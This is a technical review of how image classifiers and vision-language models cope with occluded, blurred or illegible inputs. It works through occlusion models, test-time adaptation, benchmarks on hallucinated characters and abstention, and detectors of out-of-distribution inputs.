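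Attention maps are consistent with this account. In one IRUO picture of a heavily covered tiger, Kassaw and colleagues found that a transformer's patches on the tiger gave most weight to one another and little to the covering. Van Woerden and colleagues similarly found that a model stayed focused on the visible part of a military vehicle as a solid edge slid over it. With artificial rain, the model's focus began to spread at 20% coverage and was mostly off the vehicle at 70%.

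Smaller patches should help with fine obstructions, since each patch mixes less of the object with the obstruction, but they do not help with every kind. Van Woerden and colleagues compared two otherwise similar transformers with patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The model with smaller patches kept more of its accuracy under snow (60% against 50%) and rain (55% against 46%), but less with vertical bars (55% against 61%).

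In masked pretraining, engineers hide many of the patches in each image and train a network to reconstruct them from the rest, before it learns any category names. The masked autoencoder, a well-known version, usually hides three-quarters of each image. This training needs no labels, and it rewards the network for inferring what a whole object looks like from scattered parts. It can work like Hide-and-Seek on a much larger scale, but its masks are also blank and aligned with the patches.

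It is hard to tell how much masked pretraining helps with real obstructions, because comparisons usually change several things at once. Among van Woerden and colleagues' models, a transformer with a newer pretraining method kept 72% of its accuracy on average, while one of similar size with an older method kept 65%. Neither method was masked pretraining, and the better model also received larger images (336 pixels wide instead of 224). Pretraining evidently matters, but this comparison doesn't show which part of it does.

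Evaluations can also favour methods whose training resembles the test. *MixPro* (2023) mixes two training images using a grid of patch-sized masks, and reports that a transformer trained this way does better than two alternatives at every level of patch removal. The removed patches resemble the training masks, so this is weak evidence of how well the transformer would recognise objects behind fences or branches.

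### Explaining each part of the image

CompositionalNet explicitly models occlusion. It keeps the convolutional layers of VGG-16, which turn an image into a grid of feature vectors, and replaces the final scoring layer. At each position in the grid, the new layer determines whether the object or an occluder better explains the feature vector.

The model first learns a dictionary of typical local patterns, such as a wheel or a window corner. Pattern *k* has a centre *μ_k*, which is a feature vector of length 1. The probability of finding feature vector *f_i* at position *i*, given pattern *k*, is

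P(*f_i* | *k*) = e^(*σ μ_k · f_i*) / *Z*,

where *σ* sets how closely the vector must match the centre and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both the object and the occluder are mixtures of these patterns:

- Object: P_obj(*f_i*) = Σ_k *α_ik* P(*f_i* | *k*). The weight *α_ik* is how often pattern *k* occurs at position *i* for a given category and viewpoint. For a car seen from the side, wheels are common near the bottom corners.
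- Occluder: P_occ(*f_i*) = Σ_k *β_k* P(*f_i* | *k*). The weights *β_k* are the same everywhere, because an obstruction can appear anywhere.

If *π* is the prior probability that a position is covered, the score of a category is

Σ_i log max{(1 − *π*) P_obj(*f_i*), *π* P_occ(*f_i*)}.

The network computes this score for four versions of each category, which roughly correspond to viewpoints, and keeps the best. It also learns five occluder models from photographs that contain none of the objects of interest, and uses whichever fits best. The positions where the occluder model fits better than the object model form an occlusion map, even though the training data doesn't mark which parts of an image are covered.

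The jug with the hidden spout shows the effect. The probabilities in this table are made up, and *π* is 0.5.

| Position | What the image shows | Jug | Mug | Bowl | Occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | A handle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Rim | A rim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Spout | A box | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Base | A base | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Without the occluder column, multiplying each category's probabilities makes a mug ten times as likely as a jug and gives the mug a share of 0.89. With the column, every category uses a probability of 0.1 at the spout, so the jug and mug tie at 0.48 each and the bowl gets 0.05.

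For the bowl, the model also treats the handle as an occluder, such as a loop of cable, because the occluder's probability of 0.05 is higher than the bowl's 0.01. This reduces the handle's evidence against a bowl from a factor of 50 to 10. The occluder model limits how much any one position can count against a category, which protects against misleading coverings but also weakens real evidence.

When Kortylewski and colleagues pasted objects over 60–80% of each vehicle, CompositionalNet scored 88.4% and VGG-16, an ordinary network, scored 62.2%. Neither had trained on covered objects. When real obstructions hid as much of the vehicle, CompositionalNet led by 23 points, or 17 of the 73 images. Training both models with CutPaste reduced that lead to 10 points, so an ordinary network could make up much of the gap with better training images.

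Yet CompositionalNet came last on IRUO. Its old convolutional layers can't be the whole reason, because plain VGG-16 has the same layers and beat it even on whole objects, by 75.5% to 66.7%. Both had scored about 99% on vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that IRUO's greater variety of scenes and categories is responsible.

A more specific explanation may be that the model assumes a nearly constant pose for each version of a category, as Kortylewski and colleagues state. Four versions may suit a rigid car, but a cat can curl up, stretch or climb, so its head can appear in very different positions. Similar categories are also a problem, since a parrot and another bird have much the same parts in much the same places.

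The assumption about occluders may be just as important. The occluder models come from images without any objects of interest, but in IRUO an animal often stands in front of another animal. Fur and ears in front of a cat may then look more like part of a cat than like an obstruction. IRUO's results fit this idea, since CompositionalNet's special layer gave almost no advantage over VGG-16's ordinary one against artificial covering and did worse against real obstructions. When black boxes hid more than half of the object, CompositionalNet kept 70% of the accuracy it had on whole objects, and VGG-16 kept 69%. With objects pasted from other photographs, they kept 66% and 64%. With real obstructions, they kept 48% and 57%.

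Naming an object and finding what covers it can also require conflicting features. An extended version of the CompositionalNet paper, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), explains that a classifier benefits from features that stay the same when the object is partly covered, while finding the covering requires features that change. An early version of the model could name covered objects without locating what covered them, according to *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (2019).

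The choice of layer mattered too. With pasted objects over 60–80% of the vehicle, a CompositionalNet using features from an earlier layer scored 88.1%, and one using a later layer scored 72.8%. With white boxes, the later layer did better (90.1% against 86.3%). Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that occluders with intricate outlines disturb the later layers more. Combining both layers gave the best results overall.

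### Finding and masking the occluder

OASIC, a method from April 2026, does without a model of where an object's parts belong. In *OASIC* (2026), Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt describe a system that looks for anything unlike the objects it knows, paints it grey and then chooses a classifier trained for that amount of covering. It works in five steps:

1. A tool called AnomalyDINO compares the patches of the new image with patches from clean reference pictures, one for each category. The result is an anomaly map, which gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be covered.
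2. Otsu's method chooses a threshold for that image. It tries every way of splitting the scores into a low and a high group, and keeps the one that maximizes *ω*_0 *ω*_1 (*μ*_0 − *μ*_1)², where *ω* is a group's share of the pixels and *μ* is its average score.
3. The system paints every pixel at or above the threshold a uniform mid-grey.
4. It estimates the severity of the covering as the average score over the whole anomaly map.
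5. It passes the grey-masked image to the classifier whose training best matches that severity. The team trained a separate copy for each maximum level of covering from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, using grey masks of random size up to that maximum. An estimate of 0.57 selects the copy trained with up to 60% covering.

For example, the best split of the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 is between 0.3 and 0.8. The groups hold 60% and 40% of the scores and average 0.2 and 0.85, so the quantity is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.65², or 0.101. Any other split gives 0.064 or less. Otsu's method always finds two groups if the scores differ at all, so it may grey out the most unusual parts of a fully visible car. Training on grey-masked images should limit the harm.

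The grey paint addresses a problem that the team measured separately. A classifier trained on clean pictures lost more accuracy when vegetation or rubble covered the cars than when plain grey covered the same area. Smoke, which has less texture, did less harm than either. In maps of the network's focus, it stayed on the visible parts of the car when the mask was grey, but often moved to the leaves or rubble when those covered the car. Replacing these textures with grey removes the distraction but doesn't restore the hidden information.

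Gijzen and colleagues tested OASIC on photographs of 196 types of car. They scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against the amount of covering, which is roughly its average accuracy over all levels of covering. OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained on clean images and 18.5 points higher than one trained on cars covered by vegetation. Ordinary training on the covered cars therefore gained only about 5 points over training on clean images. Both masking and the choice of classifier contributed to OASIC's result.

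These classifiers all started from DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained partly by predicting hidden patches. The size of the remaining gap suggests that such pretraining isn't enough to handle heavily covered objects, at least once the network is trained further on clean cars.

The occlusion map becomes less reliable as the covering grows. The table shows its AUROC, in per cent, for distinguishing covered pixels from visible ones. OVSeg, the method it is compared with, finds regions that match a written description such as "vegetation".

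| Share of image covered | OASIC's map, vegetation | OASIC's map, smoke | OASIC's map, rubble | OVSeg, vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.6 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 80.4 |
| 40% | 93.0 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 81.1 |
| 60% | 86.8 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| 80% | 66.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 | 73.9 |

At 80% coverage, OASIC's map of rubble is not much better than guessing, and OVSeg maps vegetation better than OASIC does. Gijzen and colleagues' statement that their map is consistently superior therefore doesn't hold for the heaviest vegetation. However, OVSeg scored only about 50% on smoke and rubble, so it would be of little use against an unexpected obstruction. A poor map matters less for estimating severity than for masking, because the estimate depends only on the average score, not on where the high scores are.

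These tests used only synthetic obstructions, which the team made by filling random smooth shapes with foliage, smoke or rubble from other photographs. The results therefore don't establish how well OASIC would recognize a car behind a real hedge, where the leaves cast shadows on the car and the gaps are smaller.

Cars are also a favourable case, since nothing in the reference pictures looks like foliage. If the known categories included both cats and dogs, a dog in front of a cat would match the dog reference picture and might not seem anomalous. Damage causes the opposite problem, because a crushed door is unlike anything in the clean pictures and the system may paint it grey as if something were in front of it. This could help the system name the car, but it would hide the damage an insurance inspector wants to see.

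Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, clean up noisy or partly covered images with a simulated network of pulsing neurons and astrocytes, slower-acting cells that regulate neurons, before passing the images to ordinary classifiers. They report that this combination stays accurate when noise or covering makes the classifiers alone fail. With a convolutional network classifying noisy digits, though, an ordinary smoothing filter did about as well as the new filter until the noise became very strong. The test images were handwritten characters and small pictures of clothes, and whether the method would help with photographs is unknown.

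### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model as new images arrive, without needing labels. The simplest form updates the model's normalisation. Many networks rescale the values in each layer using the average and spread recorded during training. Noise in the images changes both, so the network recalculates them on a batch of new images. Tent, a popular method, also changes a few weights to make the model's answers more confident by lowering their entropy, −Σ_c *p_c* log *p_c*, where *p_c* is the softmax probability of category *c*.

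This works best when the same fault affects every image in a batch. A noisy sensor shifts the numbers in a layer in much the same way for every image, so the network can measure the shift and remove it. Hedges and passers-by hide a different part of each object, so there may be no common shift to remove. Raising confidence can also make matters worse. The network gives the jug with the covered spout a share of 0.576 for "mug", and the quickest way to lower the entropy of that output is to raise the share for "mug" further.

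In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Guha Majumdar and Saha measured the gains for 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, using small photographs in ten categories. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 28 points for noise, 15 for blur, 8 for digital faults such as pixelation and 5 for weather. Its overall gain was 13.3 points, of which 12.2 could be had by recomputing the averages and spreads without changing any weights. The methods lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the original model already handled well. Snow and frost cover scattered parts of the picture, but none of the 15 corruptions puts one object in front of another.

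The need for a batch of images is also a practical obstacle. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports tests of adapting a version of ResNet-50 to one ImageNet image at a time. Without adaptation, the model classified 39.7% of moderately corrupted images correctly. With Tent, it classified only 0.2% correctly, which is close to guessing among 1,000 categories. MEMO, a method designed for single images, raised accuracy from 39.7% to 46.2%.

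Most of the direct evidence on covering comes from point clouds, which are sets of points that a laser scanner or depth camera measures on an object's surface. *MAMVI* (Kong, Jung and Jung, 2026) compares more than a dozen adaptation methods on such data. Its test sets include artificially corrupted versions of clean computer-made shapes (ModelNet-40C) and of scans of real objects (ScanObjectNN-C). The table gives the best result of any method for each kind of corruption, which overstates how well adaptation would work in practice, because nobody would know in advance which method to choose.

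| Corruption | Computer-made shapes: before (%) | After (%) | Real scans: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts of points (Gaussian noise) | 59.1 | 84.0 | 18.8 | 60.9 |
| Impulse noise | 31.7 | 77.4 | 18.4 | 54.0 |
| Occlusion | 38.5 | 55.8 | 6.7 | 9.7 |

Adaptation helped with occlusion on the computer-made shapes, though less than with noise, and hardly at all on the real scans. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Test-time Adaptation via Graph Spectral Driven Point Shift*, found the same pattern with three other networks. On the real scans, accuracy under occlusion stayed between about 9% and 12% for every method, close to the 6.7% expected from random guessing among the 15 categories. On the same scans with added background points instead, their own method raised one network's accuracy from 41.0% to 69.5%. The low scores under occlusion may mean that too little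 of the object was left to recognize, in which case no adaptation could help.

Kong and colleagues' method, MAMVI, hides random patches of each point cloud in 12 different ways and trains the network to give the same answer each time. Before that, the network learned by reconstructing hidden patches. Neither form of masking gave it an advantage on the occluded real scans, where it reached 8.3%. Masking random patches leaves visible pieces all over the object, but a real obstruction or a single viewpoint can hide a whole side.

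Objects are easier to recognize when less of them is missing. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a rise from 41.1% to 47.1% on computer-made shapes with local parts missing. Its average gain over seven corruptions was 8 points, so missing parts were not an unusually hard case. Some methods for photographs, including the one in *Family Matters* (2025), blank part of each test image to train the model, not to test it on covered objects.

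Adaptation may work better when it is designed to handle covering from the start. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Occlusion Resilient Human Pose Estimation* (2025) adapts a model that locates people's joints, using unlabelled images from the new setting before the model goes into use. The method starts with lightly covered people, moves on to heavily covered ones, and rules out poses that a human body can't take. The paper reports results about 7% better than those of comparable methods on covered people. Knowledge of anatomy limits where the hidden joints could be, which is information that a batch of covered images can't supply.

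## What do vision-language models say about parts they cannot see?

Vision-language models can reply that something is hidden or illegible, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. In tests they seldom do so unless told they can. They usually fill the gap with something likely, such as a common word or a round number. The guess may be right, but nothing in the answer distinguishes it from something the model read in the image.

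### A smudged total

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens, adds the tokens of the question, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, softmax gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. The probabilities also reflect which words and numbers tend to go together in the text the model was trained on.

Suppose an invoice lists two items at 45.00 and 35.00, and a smudge covers the second digit of the total. The items total 80.00, but the printed total is 86.00 because of a delivery charge on a line that has faded. Going by the rest of the invoice, the missing digit is 0 with probability 0.9, 6 with probability 0.05 and 8 with probability 0.05. An ideal reader multiplies each probability by how well that digit fits the visible ink, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

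| Print | Fit of the ink with 0, 6, 8 | Probability of 0, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.15, **0.84**, 0.01 |
| Partly smudged | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | **0.67**, 0.30, 0.04 |
| Fully smudged | Equal | **0.90**, 0.05, 0.05 |

In the partly smudged print, the ink favours 6 over 0 by eight to one, yet the best guess is still 80.00. If most invoices add up, this guess will usually be right. But an auditor is looking for the totals that don't add up, and the guess is wrong for those. An image generator has the same problem when it draws an unbroken surface over a hidden crack.

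The answer "8?.00, second digit illegible" would help the auditor more. Unlike a classifier that has to choose one of ten digits, a vision-language model can give that answer.

### Separating legible from illegible characters

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether models give such answers. Its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about receipts, identity cards and similar documents. The team degraded some of the characters in the answers, for example by blurring or covering them. The model must copy the legible characters. It must also copy characters that are partly hidden but still recognisable to a person, and list them as unclear. It must leave a space for any character that nobody could read. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a completely covered "t" and "i", so the correct reading has a gap between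 "Beau" and "ful".

The edit distance is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the correct text. This is divided by the length of the longer text, and the score is 1 minus the result. Each model gets separate scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final reading.

| Score on KIE-HVQA, June 2025 (%) | Clear | Unclear | Final reading | Average |
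|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.1 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| The team's model, trained on worked examples | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| The same model after further training with rewards | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

These scores do not measure how often models invent characters. GPT-4o reads ordinary documents well but scored only 22.8% on characters that had nothing wrong with them, so the benchmark probably also measures whether a model sorts and lists characters in the requested way. A model can also invent a character and still score well on the final reading. If the correct reading of the invoice is "8 .00" and the model writes "80.00", only one of the five characters is wrong and the score is 80%.

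The team built its own model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on worked examples whose reasoning pointed out the unclear characters. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward *r* based on the three scores. Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An answer's advantage is (*r* − mean)/*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation and both it and the mean are calculated from the rewards for that group of answers. If four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. An answer that correctly leaves a gap for the smudge gets a higher reward than one that fills it in, so the model gradually learns to leave gaps.

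Rewarding the model for recognising uncertainty raised its score on unclear characters. It scored 61.3% on them when all three scores counted towards the reward, compared with 44.2% when the team rewarded only the clear characters. The training hardly affected ordinary reading. On three standard sets of questions, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183 points, and the original scored 181, 181 and 182.

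How much the training improved the model is less certain. In the paper, the original model and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times larger, have identical KIE-HVQA scores in every column, so one set is probably a copying error. The trained model had also been trained on the answer format and this kind of artificial damage, unlike the others.

### Real words and meaningless ones

A model can also misread text that is in plain view. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (June 2025), Liu, Shu and colleagues edited two photographed signs, changing "PULL" to "PULLa" and "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL". The models they tried still gave the original words. On two standard collections of text in photographs, models read meaningful text much better than meaningless text.

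The team then collected 1,730 examples, many with isolated numbers, incomplete words or rare strings of letters. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model reports most of the correct answers and few wrong ones. People scored 96.8, GPT-4o 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, scored 48.3, so greater size and general ability did not prevent the problem.

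To see where the errors arise, the researchers went through two models layer by layer, comparing the probability of the correct token with that of the wrong one the model eventually wrote. Layers that attended more to the part of the image containing the text tended to favour the correct token. The correlation between attention to the text and preference for the wrong token was between −0.68 and −0.80.

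The team then combined 10% of the most attentive layer's output with 90% of the final layer's. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8. The model therefore contained some information about the actual letters that had not reached its answer. However, the gain closed only about a ninth of the gap to human performance. Asking another small model to re-examine the image and check its first answer helped even less, raising its score from 46.5 to 46.8.

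Newer studies have found similar errors in printed books. In *Reading or Guessing?* (May 2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered individual characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions, then tested five open vision-language models and two traditional text-recognition systems on them. Every vision-language model's transcriptions differed more from the altered text than either traditional system's. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (July 2026) calls this kind of error "silent rewriting". *When Low CER is Not Enough* (July 2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that better benchmark scores may partly reflect knowledge of modern language rather than better reading of unclear text.

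Guessing from context can still be useful. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (October 2026) trained a model to use context when reading the kind of blurred text that smart glasses record. On text no more than 20 pixels in size, it did better than much larger models. A likely reading of a sign may help someone find a café, but anyone copying a prescription needs to know which digits are guesses.

### Blurred pictures and steady scores

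On some standard sets of questions, degrading the images barely lowers models' scores, though it should if the models depend on what they can see. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (June 2025), Xing, Guo and colleagues added noise, two kinds of blur, snow or fog to the images in several benchmarks. The table shows accuracy before and after defocus blur, which makes a picture look out of focus.

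| Accuracy, clear → blurred, June 2025 (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 23.3 → 24.4 | 26.5 → 25.7 | 61.6 → 56.5 |
| ScienceQA (science questions with pictures) | 64.9 → 65.2 | 71.3 → 72.1 | 79.3 → 75.7 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) | 58.2 → 54.1 | 63.8 → 51.5 | 77.9 → 54.2 |

Xing and colleagues call the gains a paradox and suggest that degraded images may help a model focus on what matters. They found that LLaVA-1.5's attention became more concentrated as the images got worse, but concentrated attention can still be in the wrong place. LLaVA-1.5 also gained an average of only 1.1 points on MathVista over all five kinds of degradation.

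A simpler explanation is that the models answered many of these questions without using much of the image. A multiple-choice science question may need only general knowledge. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly from the text alone and another 20 by using the image. If blur makes it fail on a quarter of those 20, its score falls only from 80 to 75.

The results fit this explanation better than they fit general robustness. On TextVQA, where the answer usually has to come from the picture, all three models lost accuracy under every kind of degradation. Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the three on clear images, never improved with degradation on any of these three benchmarks. Even TextVQA may understate the damage. Liu, Shu and colleagues note that most of its text consists of clear, meaningful words, which a model can often guess.

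A direct test would be to ask the same questions with no image. If LLaVA-1.5 still scored about 65% on ScienceQA, its steady score under blur would not be evidence of robustness. If it scored much lower, it must have been getting useful information from the blurred pictures. Without that comparison, the explanation is likely but unproven.

### Counting and finding hidden objects

The visible part of a scene sometimes justifies a conclusion about the hidden part. In *CAPTURe* (April 2025), Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues covered part of a regular arrangement, such as rows of bottle caps, with a black box. They told models to assume the pattern continued behind the box and to count all the objects. The benchmark has 924 photographs and 1,250 simple drawings of dots or squares.

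The error for each image is 100 × |true count − answer|/(true count + answer). When GPT-4o counted 16 bread rolls instead of 20, for example, its error was 100 × 4/36, or 11.1%. On the photographs, its average error was 13.3% without the box and 14.8% with it, so hidden objects did not cause most of the error. The box raised the other three models' errors more, by between 6.6 and 10.4 points. On a sample of 100 covered photographs, people had an average error of 3.8% and GPT-4o had one of 14.1%.

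Pothiraj and colleagues separated the difficulty of seeing the visible objects from that of inferring the hidden ones. When they gave GPT-4o the coordinates of the visible objects as text, its error on the covered photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. When they gave it the coordinates of all the objects, including the hidden ones, its error fell to 2.9%. When they used an image generator to fill in the covered area instead, its error rose slightly, from 14.8% to 15.9%.

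The wrong answers also skewed toward familiar numbers. On the drawings, GPT-4o answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, and two other models did the same with 5 and 10. Groups of 8, 9, 10 or 12 form neat grids, and these numbers and 5 are all common in everyday groupings or as round numbers, much as 80.00 is a likely total for the invoice.

Newer models still struggle with related tasks. In *StateSight* (August 2026), Lin asked models to count the cubes in towers where some cubes were hidden. GPT-5.5 was right on 33.3% of 300 pictures and Claude Sonnet 5 on 18.7%, while people averaged 68.8% on a smaller set. GPT-5.5 scored even lower, 28.3%, at counting connected groups of cells in a grid, which doesn't depend on hidden objects. So, as with CAPTURe, a low score doesn't by itself show that hidden objects are the main difficulty.

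*SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) sets a harder task, in which a model must locate a completely hidden object. For example, a model told to unplug a lamp has to work out where the socket is from the surrounding furniture. The model draws a box on the image, and the answer counts as correct if the box contains the whole target and covers less than a quarter of the image. On 855 such tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 15.2% of the time and people 66.4%. Some models chose a visible object that resembled the target, such as a nearby power switch instead of the hidden socket.

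Telling Gemini 3 Flash to ignore visible objects raised its success rate to 25.0%. Chen, Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of reasoning ability that the model does not normally use. However, the corners of its boxes were, on average, further from the target's corners than before. Its success rate rose even more, from 17.2% to 31.2%, under a looser rule that allowed boxes of up to half the image. Part of the gain may therefore come from drawing bigger boxes.

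Adding common-sense hints about where such objects usually are, but not the instruction to ignore visible ones, reduced the success rate to 5.3%. The team suspects that models have trouble turning a correct description into a position in the image.

### Permission to decline

Counting behind a box makes sense only because the instructions say the pattern continues. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, August 2026) tests what models do when nothing justifies an answer. The benchmark has 1,404 pairs of video questions, built with a physics simulator, and each pair has one answerable and one unanswerable version. In 202 of the pairs, a wall hides the outcome in the unanswerable version. In others, the video stops too early or the question makes no sense.

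When the instructions didn't mention declining, the 16 models seldom declined to answer questions about the videos with a wall. The share of questions they declined ranged from 0.3% for GPT-5 Mini to 23.7% for GPT-5 Pro, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 11.0%. The researchers then told the models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The next table combines all the kinds of unanswerable question.

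| Before → after the instruction, August 2026 (%) | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 → 83 | 1.5 → 4.2 | 72 → 72 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 → 64 | 0.7 → 1.7 | 72 → 71 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28 → 39 | 1.1 → 8.9 | 54 → 52 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 → 76 | 2.8 → 25.6 | 47 → 46 |

For the two larger models, one sentence in the instructions prevented most of the unjustified answers and led them to decline few questions they could have answered. Gemma, a small open model, also declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. The team's main score penalises this by multiplying accuracy by the difference between the first two columns, so a model that always or never declines gets zero. The best score was 0.292 without the instruction and 0.568 with it, out of a possible 1.

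The unjustified answers often included invented evidence. The researchers classified about 100 of them from each of six models and found that between 87% and 99% described things the video didn't show.

Pramono and colleagues argue that models detect missing evidence internally but that their answers don't reflect it. They trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the internal activity of Qwen3-VL 8B, then tested it on a different kind of question. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the best of 37 layers for each test. The signal remained when they used only questions that the model had wrongly answered.

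Changing this internal activity also changed the answers. When the team shifted it towards the pattern for unanswerable questions, Qwen3-VL 8B declined to answer 54% of answerable questions, up from 11%. This worked only when the instructions allowed the model to decline. Under the ordinary instructions, the rate rose only from 0% to 1%.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make models more cautious. Gemini 2.5 Flash generally declined to answer more often when it reasoned first. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in 24% of the unjustified answers the team examined, but answered anyway.

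Newer models aren't always better at declining to answer. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, August 2026) included impossible questions, such as what the last digit of pi is. By its automatic measure, GPT-5 failed to refuse 68.5% of the time, GPT-5.1 82.0% and GPT-5.2 85.5%. These figures are weak evidence about how models handle hidden objects, because the questions don't involve any and the measure agreed with human judges in only 74% of cases. *VB* (March 2026), which tests judgements about what is visible in photographs and lets models abstain, ranked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside Gemini 3.1 Pro and above GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and may do better.

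## Can a system tell that an input is too damaged to trust?

Detectors can catch some damaged inputs, such as an image with almost no signal, but not an object whose visible parts look exactly like an intact object of another category. For other inputs, success depends on the detector, the network and the kind of damage. It also depends on which inputs the detector should flag, and researchers disagree about that.

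### The vigilance test

Some early neural networks sort inputs into categories and test each choice before accepting it. They are based on adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976 as a theory of human cognition. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) describes a version for features with values between 0 and 1.

The network stores a prototype *w_j* for each category *j*. When an input *I* arrives, the network chooses the category with the highest value of

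|*I* ∧ *w_j*| / (*α* + |*w_j*|),

where ∧ takes the smaller of the two numbers at each position, the bars add up the entries, and *α* is a small positive constant. It then tests the chosen category *J* against a threshold *ρ*, called the vigilance:

|*I* ∧ *w_J*| / |*I*| ≥ *ρ*.

If the category passes, the network accepts it and adjusts the prototype. If not, the network rules that category out for this input and tries the next best one. When no stored category passes, the network starts a new one. Higher vigilance produces narrower categories. *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1993) explains that at very high vigilance, the network stores individual examples.

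The left side of the test is the share of the input that the prototype accounts for. Prototype parts missing from the input do not lower it. The table shows the effect on the jug, mug and bowl from the earlier example, with parts listed in the order handle, rim, spout, base. The last column is for a variant described below.

| Input | Category tested | Basic match | Match with complement coding |
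|---|---|---|---|
| Jug with covered spout (1, 1, 0, 1) | Jug | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Jug with only the rim visible (0, 1, 0, 0) | Jug | 1/1 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Bowl with a cable mistaken for a handle (1, 1, 0, 1) | Bowl | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Blank image (0, 0, 0, 0) | Bowl | 0/0, undefined | 2/4 = 0.5 |

With a vigilance of 0.7, the basic test accepts a jug with only its rim visible but rejects a complete bowl with one extra part. It therefore tolerates missing parts but not added ones. This makes the test better suited to an object with a piece broken off than to one behind a hedge, because a hedge adds features as well as hiding them.

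An input can pass the vigilance test and still be put in the wrong category. The covered jug fits the jug and mug prototypes equally well, with a match of 1 for both. The choice value is 3/(*α* + 4) for the jug and 3/(*α* + 3) for the mug, so the network chooses the mug, which passes the vigilance test at every setting.

Accepting damaged inputs can also harm the memory. In the fastest form of learning, the new prototype is *I* ∧ *w_J*. If a network that knew only jugs accepted the jug with the covered spout, its jug prototype would become (1, 1, 0, 1). That prototype could never regain the spout, because these weights can only fall. Carpenter and colleagues offer a slower form of learning that removes a part from a prototype only if it is persistently missing, so a few noisy or partial inputs do little damage.

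Their other option, complement coding, gives the input a second value, 1 − *x*, for every feature *x*, so that the absence of a part also counts as a feature. *An Ensemble Semi-Supervised Adaptive Resonance Theory Model with Explanation Capability* (2023) still uses it. The values in the doubled input always add up to the number of original features, four in this example. Complement coding was mainly meant to stop the network from creating more and more categories as its prototypes wore away. As a side effect, a missing part now reduces the match by a quarter, as does an added part. The jug with only its rim visible no longer passes, but the network still records a hidden spout as an absent one.

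A failed test is not a warning either. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019) notes that an unused category always passes. If a blank image failed the tests for jug, mug and bowl, the network would create a new category for blank images. To get an alarm, an engineer would have to switch off learning and treat the failed search as the signal.

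### Three common scores

Most current detectors are added to a classifier after it has been trained. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives formulas for several of them. In the three below, *f_c* is the classifier's score for category *c* before softmax, *p_c* is the score after softmax, *h* is the feature vector and *μ_c* is the average feature vector for category *c* in training. Each formula gives higher values for more familiar inputs, so the detector flags inputs with low values.

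- Maximum softmax probability: max_c *p_c*. This is the softmax confidence.
- Energy score: log Σ_c *e*^(*f_c*). It depends on how high the category scores are, as well as on the gaps between them.
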